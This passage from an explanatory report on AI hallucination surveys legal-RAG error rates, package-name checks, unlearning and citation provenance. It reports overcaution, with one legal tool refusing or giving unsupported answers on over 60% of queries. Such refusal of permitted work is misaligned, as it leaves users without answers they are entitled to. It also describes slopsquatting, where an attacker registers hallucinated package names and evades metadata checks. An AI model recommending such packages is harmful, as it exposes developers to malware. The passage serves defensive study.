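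Raj and Sahu recommend using a second model from a different family, because related models may repeat each other's inventions. But their detector also flags correct import names such as "pil", and it will flag the same correct line from a second model, even one from a different family.

### Checking whether the source supports the claim

A citation can point to a real document that doesn't support the claim, so a checker has to read the document as well as find it. In law, the source must also meet Taranukhin and Shwartz's other conditions for warrant, such as applying in the right place and on the right date. Agents' reports are easier to check because the agent's own records serve as the source. FaithDetector uses these records to catch most false reports.

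Many legal research tools try to avoid the problem by searching a collection of real documents, giving the model the passages they find, and asking it to answer from them. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight such systems on 317 questions about the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and a national civil code. They tested six of the eight on another 142 questions written by a legal expert. The table gives the share of those six systems' answers that contained at least one claim the evidence contradicted or didn't support.

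| Search method and model | GDPR | Civil code | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil code, expert's questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keywords, GPT-5 | 20.1% | 8.3% | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| Meaning, GPT-5 | 36.2% | 22.0% | 18.3% | 25.4% |
| Keywords, GPT-4 | 30.9% | 15.5% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| Meaning, GPT-4 | 20.1% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Keywords, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 45.8% | 42.3% | 40.8% |
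| Meaning, Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3% | 32.1% | 25.4% | 33.8% |

Neither search method was consistently better. Das and colleagues conclude that improving the search alone is unlikely to solve the problem. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4 on the expert's questions, partly because its longer answers contained more claims that could be wrong.

The lowest rates may be too low. They cover both contradicted and unsupported claims, so they should be at least as high as the rates for contradicted claims alone. But for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the paper reports 8.3% for both kinds together and 16.6% for contradicted claims alone. The two measures probably compare the answers with different texts.

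False premises remain difficult even when the model can consult the law. One question asked how the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments to a public registry "for transparency". The GDPR has no such requirement, though some people might think it should. Many systems accepted the premise and based their answers on it. On the expert's 26 false-premise questions about the GDPR, GPT-5 with keyword search gave a flawed answer 30.8% of the time, compared with 15.6% for general questions.

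Public figures for the biggest commercial tools are older. The 17% to 33% rates that Demir cites come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which tested products from 2024. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33% of queries and Lexis+ AI on 17%, according to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). Magesh and colleagues note that Lexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". That claim could be true even if the tool misdescribed every case it linked to.

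Both companies have since released new products, but there seems to be no comparable public test of them. Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared three other legal tools and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 questions, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that the market leaders chose not to take part. The newer products aren't free of errors. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) describes an April 2026 ruling in which a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel.

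### Training the model to abstain or to unlearn

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that takes points away for wrong answers, which would reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know. The rule would reduce the number of false claims, but the remaining ones could still lean toward what should be true. Suppose 80% of note-taking apps can export notes. At any confidence threshold below 80%, a model that knows nothing else about an app would still say that it can export notes, and it would be wrong only about apps that lack this useful feature.

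There is less evidence on how well such training works. The leading models' hallucination rates range from 4% to 59%, which shows that some abstain far more readily than others, but not which part of their training made the difference. Training a model only to avoid a false answer may lead it to invent another. Spracklen and colleagues describe work by Tan and colleagues that addresses this by training the model to fall back on a reply such as "I'm not sure".

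Adaptive unlearning, a method from Spracklen and colleagues, trains a model to name real software packages rather than invented ones. They start with 20 coding requests that lead the model to name both kinds. The model answers each request several times, and a program looks up every package name in a saved copy of the PyPI list. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model would have written before. After several rounds of training on these answers, the model writes new ones and the process repeats. When a request stops producing invented names, the model rewords it, so that it doesn't learn to avoid them for only one wording.

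One request was for a web framework that supports two standards, WSGI and ASGI. The model first recommended packages called "wsgi" and "asgi", which fit the request but didn't exist. During training, the probabilities of these names fell toward zero, while those of "uvicorn" and "wsgiref" rose to near certainty. This improvement is imperfect, because wsgiref comes with Python and nobody needs to install it.

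The share of invented names fell from 21.2% to 2.6% in a model with 7 billion parameters and from 27.8% to 6.1% in one with 16 billion. The smaller model's average score on coding tests rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.6%, but the larger one's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. Liu, Liu and colleagues report that an earlier method, which trained models on answers without invented names, lowered one model's score on a coding test even further, from 72.6% to 45.7%.

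These results may not carry over to new tasks. Each of the 40 test requests, which Spracklen and colleagues call unseen, is a rewording of one of the 20 training requests. The model may have learned which packages suit those 20 tasks without becoming any more accurate on others.

### When an attacker registers the name

PackMonitor, a simple lookup and adaptive unlearning all rely on the package registry, so slopsquatting can defeat all three. Once an attacker has published malware under an invented name, PackMonitor lets the model write that name, and a lookup finds it in the registry.

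The effect on unlearning is worse, because the training then reinforces an invented name instead of removing it. If someone had registered "asgi" before Spracklen and colleagues saved their copy of the package list, the program would have marked it as real and the training would have made the model recommend it more often. They warn that nothing in the process would reveal this, and recommend auditing the list before training.

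Hillah and colleagues' detector adds a second check for package names that exist. It looks at the package's registration date, how many versions it has, and whether it lists an author. In their tests, this check flagged two packages that a plain lookup had passed. One was "pyzenith", which had appeared on PyPI about five months earlier with no author listed. All six models used it because the request included its name.

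The detector gave pyzenith a 30% chance of being a problem, which is low enough that the software leaves it for a person to review instead of blocking it. Hillah and colleagues don't claim that the package is malicious, and many honest new projects look the same. The 30% is their own judgment rather than a measured rate. An attacker who knows about the check could evade it by filling in an author's name and publishing several versions, or by waiting.

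A company can protect itself better by having PackMonitor use a short list of packages that its own staff have reviewed, instead of PyPI's list. However, this also blocks every useful package that the staff haven't reviewed yet.

### Labelling where a statement came from

A chatbot could mark each statement in its answer as looked up, remembered or inferred. It might label "The manual describes a Share menu" as looked up and "The export button is probably there" as inferred. In tools that search for sources, citations already serve as a rough "looked up" label, because readers take a citation to mean that the statement came from the source.

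Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model uses the passages it finds when it answers a question. They took questions that a model had answered with a date that also appeared in those passages. They changed the date everywhere in the passages, say from 1932 to 1962, and asked again. A model that answers "1962" is using the passages, and one that still answers "1932" is relying on memory.

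The six models relied on memory in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases that could be classified. The rate was lower when the false date was close to the real one and higher when it was more than a century off, so no single figure is correct. Among the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the remembered answers still included a citation, about the same share as the answers that came from the passages. Readers could therefore tell almost nothing from a citation about whether an answer came from memory or from the passages.

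Abbas and colleagues also tried software that checks whether a passage supports a statement, but it did no better than chance at picking out the remembered answers. They argue that this is because a model chooses a citation that agrees with what it has already written. In ordinary use, where memory and source often agree, such a check would find nothing wrong. But in this experiment they had removed the remembered date from every passage, so the citations didn't agree with the answers. Searching the cited passage for the date would have caught these cases, which suggests that the software was bad at noticing a changed date.

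In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model in the main series, gave the date from the passage, the date it had learned in training, and a note that the source seemed wrong. This was more useful because a reader who sees both dates knows there is something to check.

Labels that mark statements as inferred have had less testing. *LaunderBench* (2026) tested whether 12 models could sort the reports in a chain into direct observation, testimony and hearsay. Some did so perfectly, while others labelled second-hand reports as first-hand. These were other people's statements, and to label its own, a model would also have to recognise when it has filled a gap with whatever is usual or sensible.

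Even accurate labels help only if people act on them. Most of the evidence concerns what people think of such tools, and people can like a label but still ignore it. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that eight people rated the usefulness of the source passages its system showed them at an average of 4.75 out of 5. In another study, 24 users, who were fellow students of one of the researchers, gave Raj and Sahu's package checker 4.4 out of 5.

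*PaperTrail* (2026) uses a better design. 26 people in research roles worked on realistic tasks, both with ordinary source links and with a display that matches each claim to its evidence. A similar study could include a few false statements, label some as looked up and others as inferred, and count how many of each readers check.

### Refusals, old sources and questions without a registry

Caution can greatly reduce the number of useful answers a model gives. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI refused or gave an answer without proper support on more than 60% of queries, according to Magesh and colleagues. In Liu, Liu and colleagues' tests, CodeLlama's rate of invented packages fell from 6.3% to 1.3% when they gave it a list of relevant package names and had it check its own work. But the number of real packages it recommended also fell, from 941 to 228.

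Sources also go out of date. PackMonitor blocks a new package until someone updates its list, and a legal tool with last year's statutes may accurately cite a rule that has since been repealed. A chatbot that relied on an old copy of Soundslice's manual would wrongly tell guitarists that the site can't import ASCII tablature. Old manuals leave out newer features, so a developer who replaced guesses with an old manual might see fewer false claims that a feature exists and more false claims that it doesn't.

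For many questions, there is nothing to check an answer against. Spracklen and colleagues restrict their method to fields where a program can look up the right answer, such as package registries and bibliographic databases. No registry records whether a landlord really accepts housing vouchers, or whether a company's support desk will email customers their notes if they ask. Even the question about the export button can be hard to settle. If the manual doesn't mention one, the chatbot could tell the woman that most apps like hers can export notes, that it found no sign hers can, and that the support desk would know.
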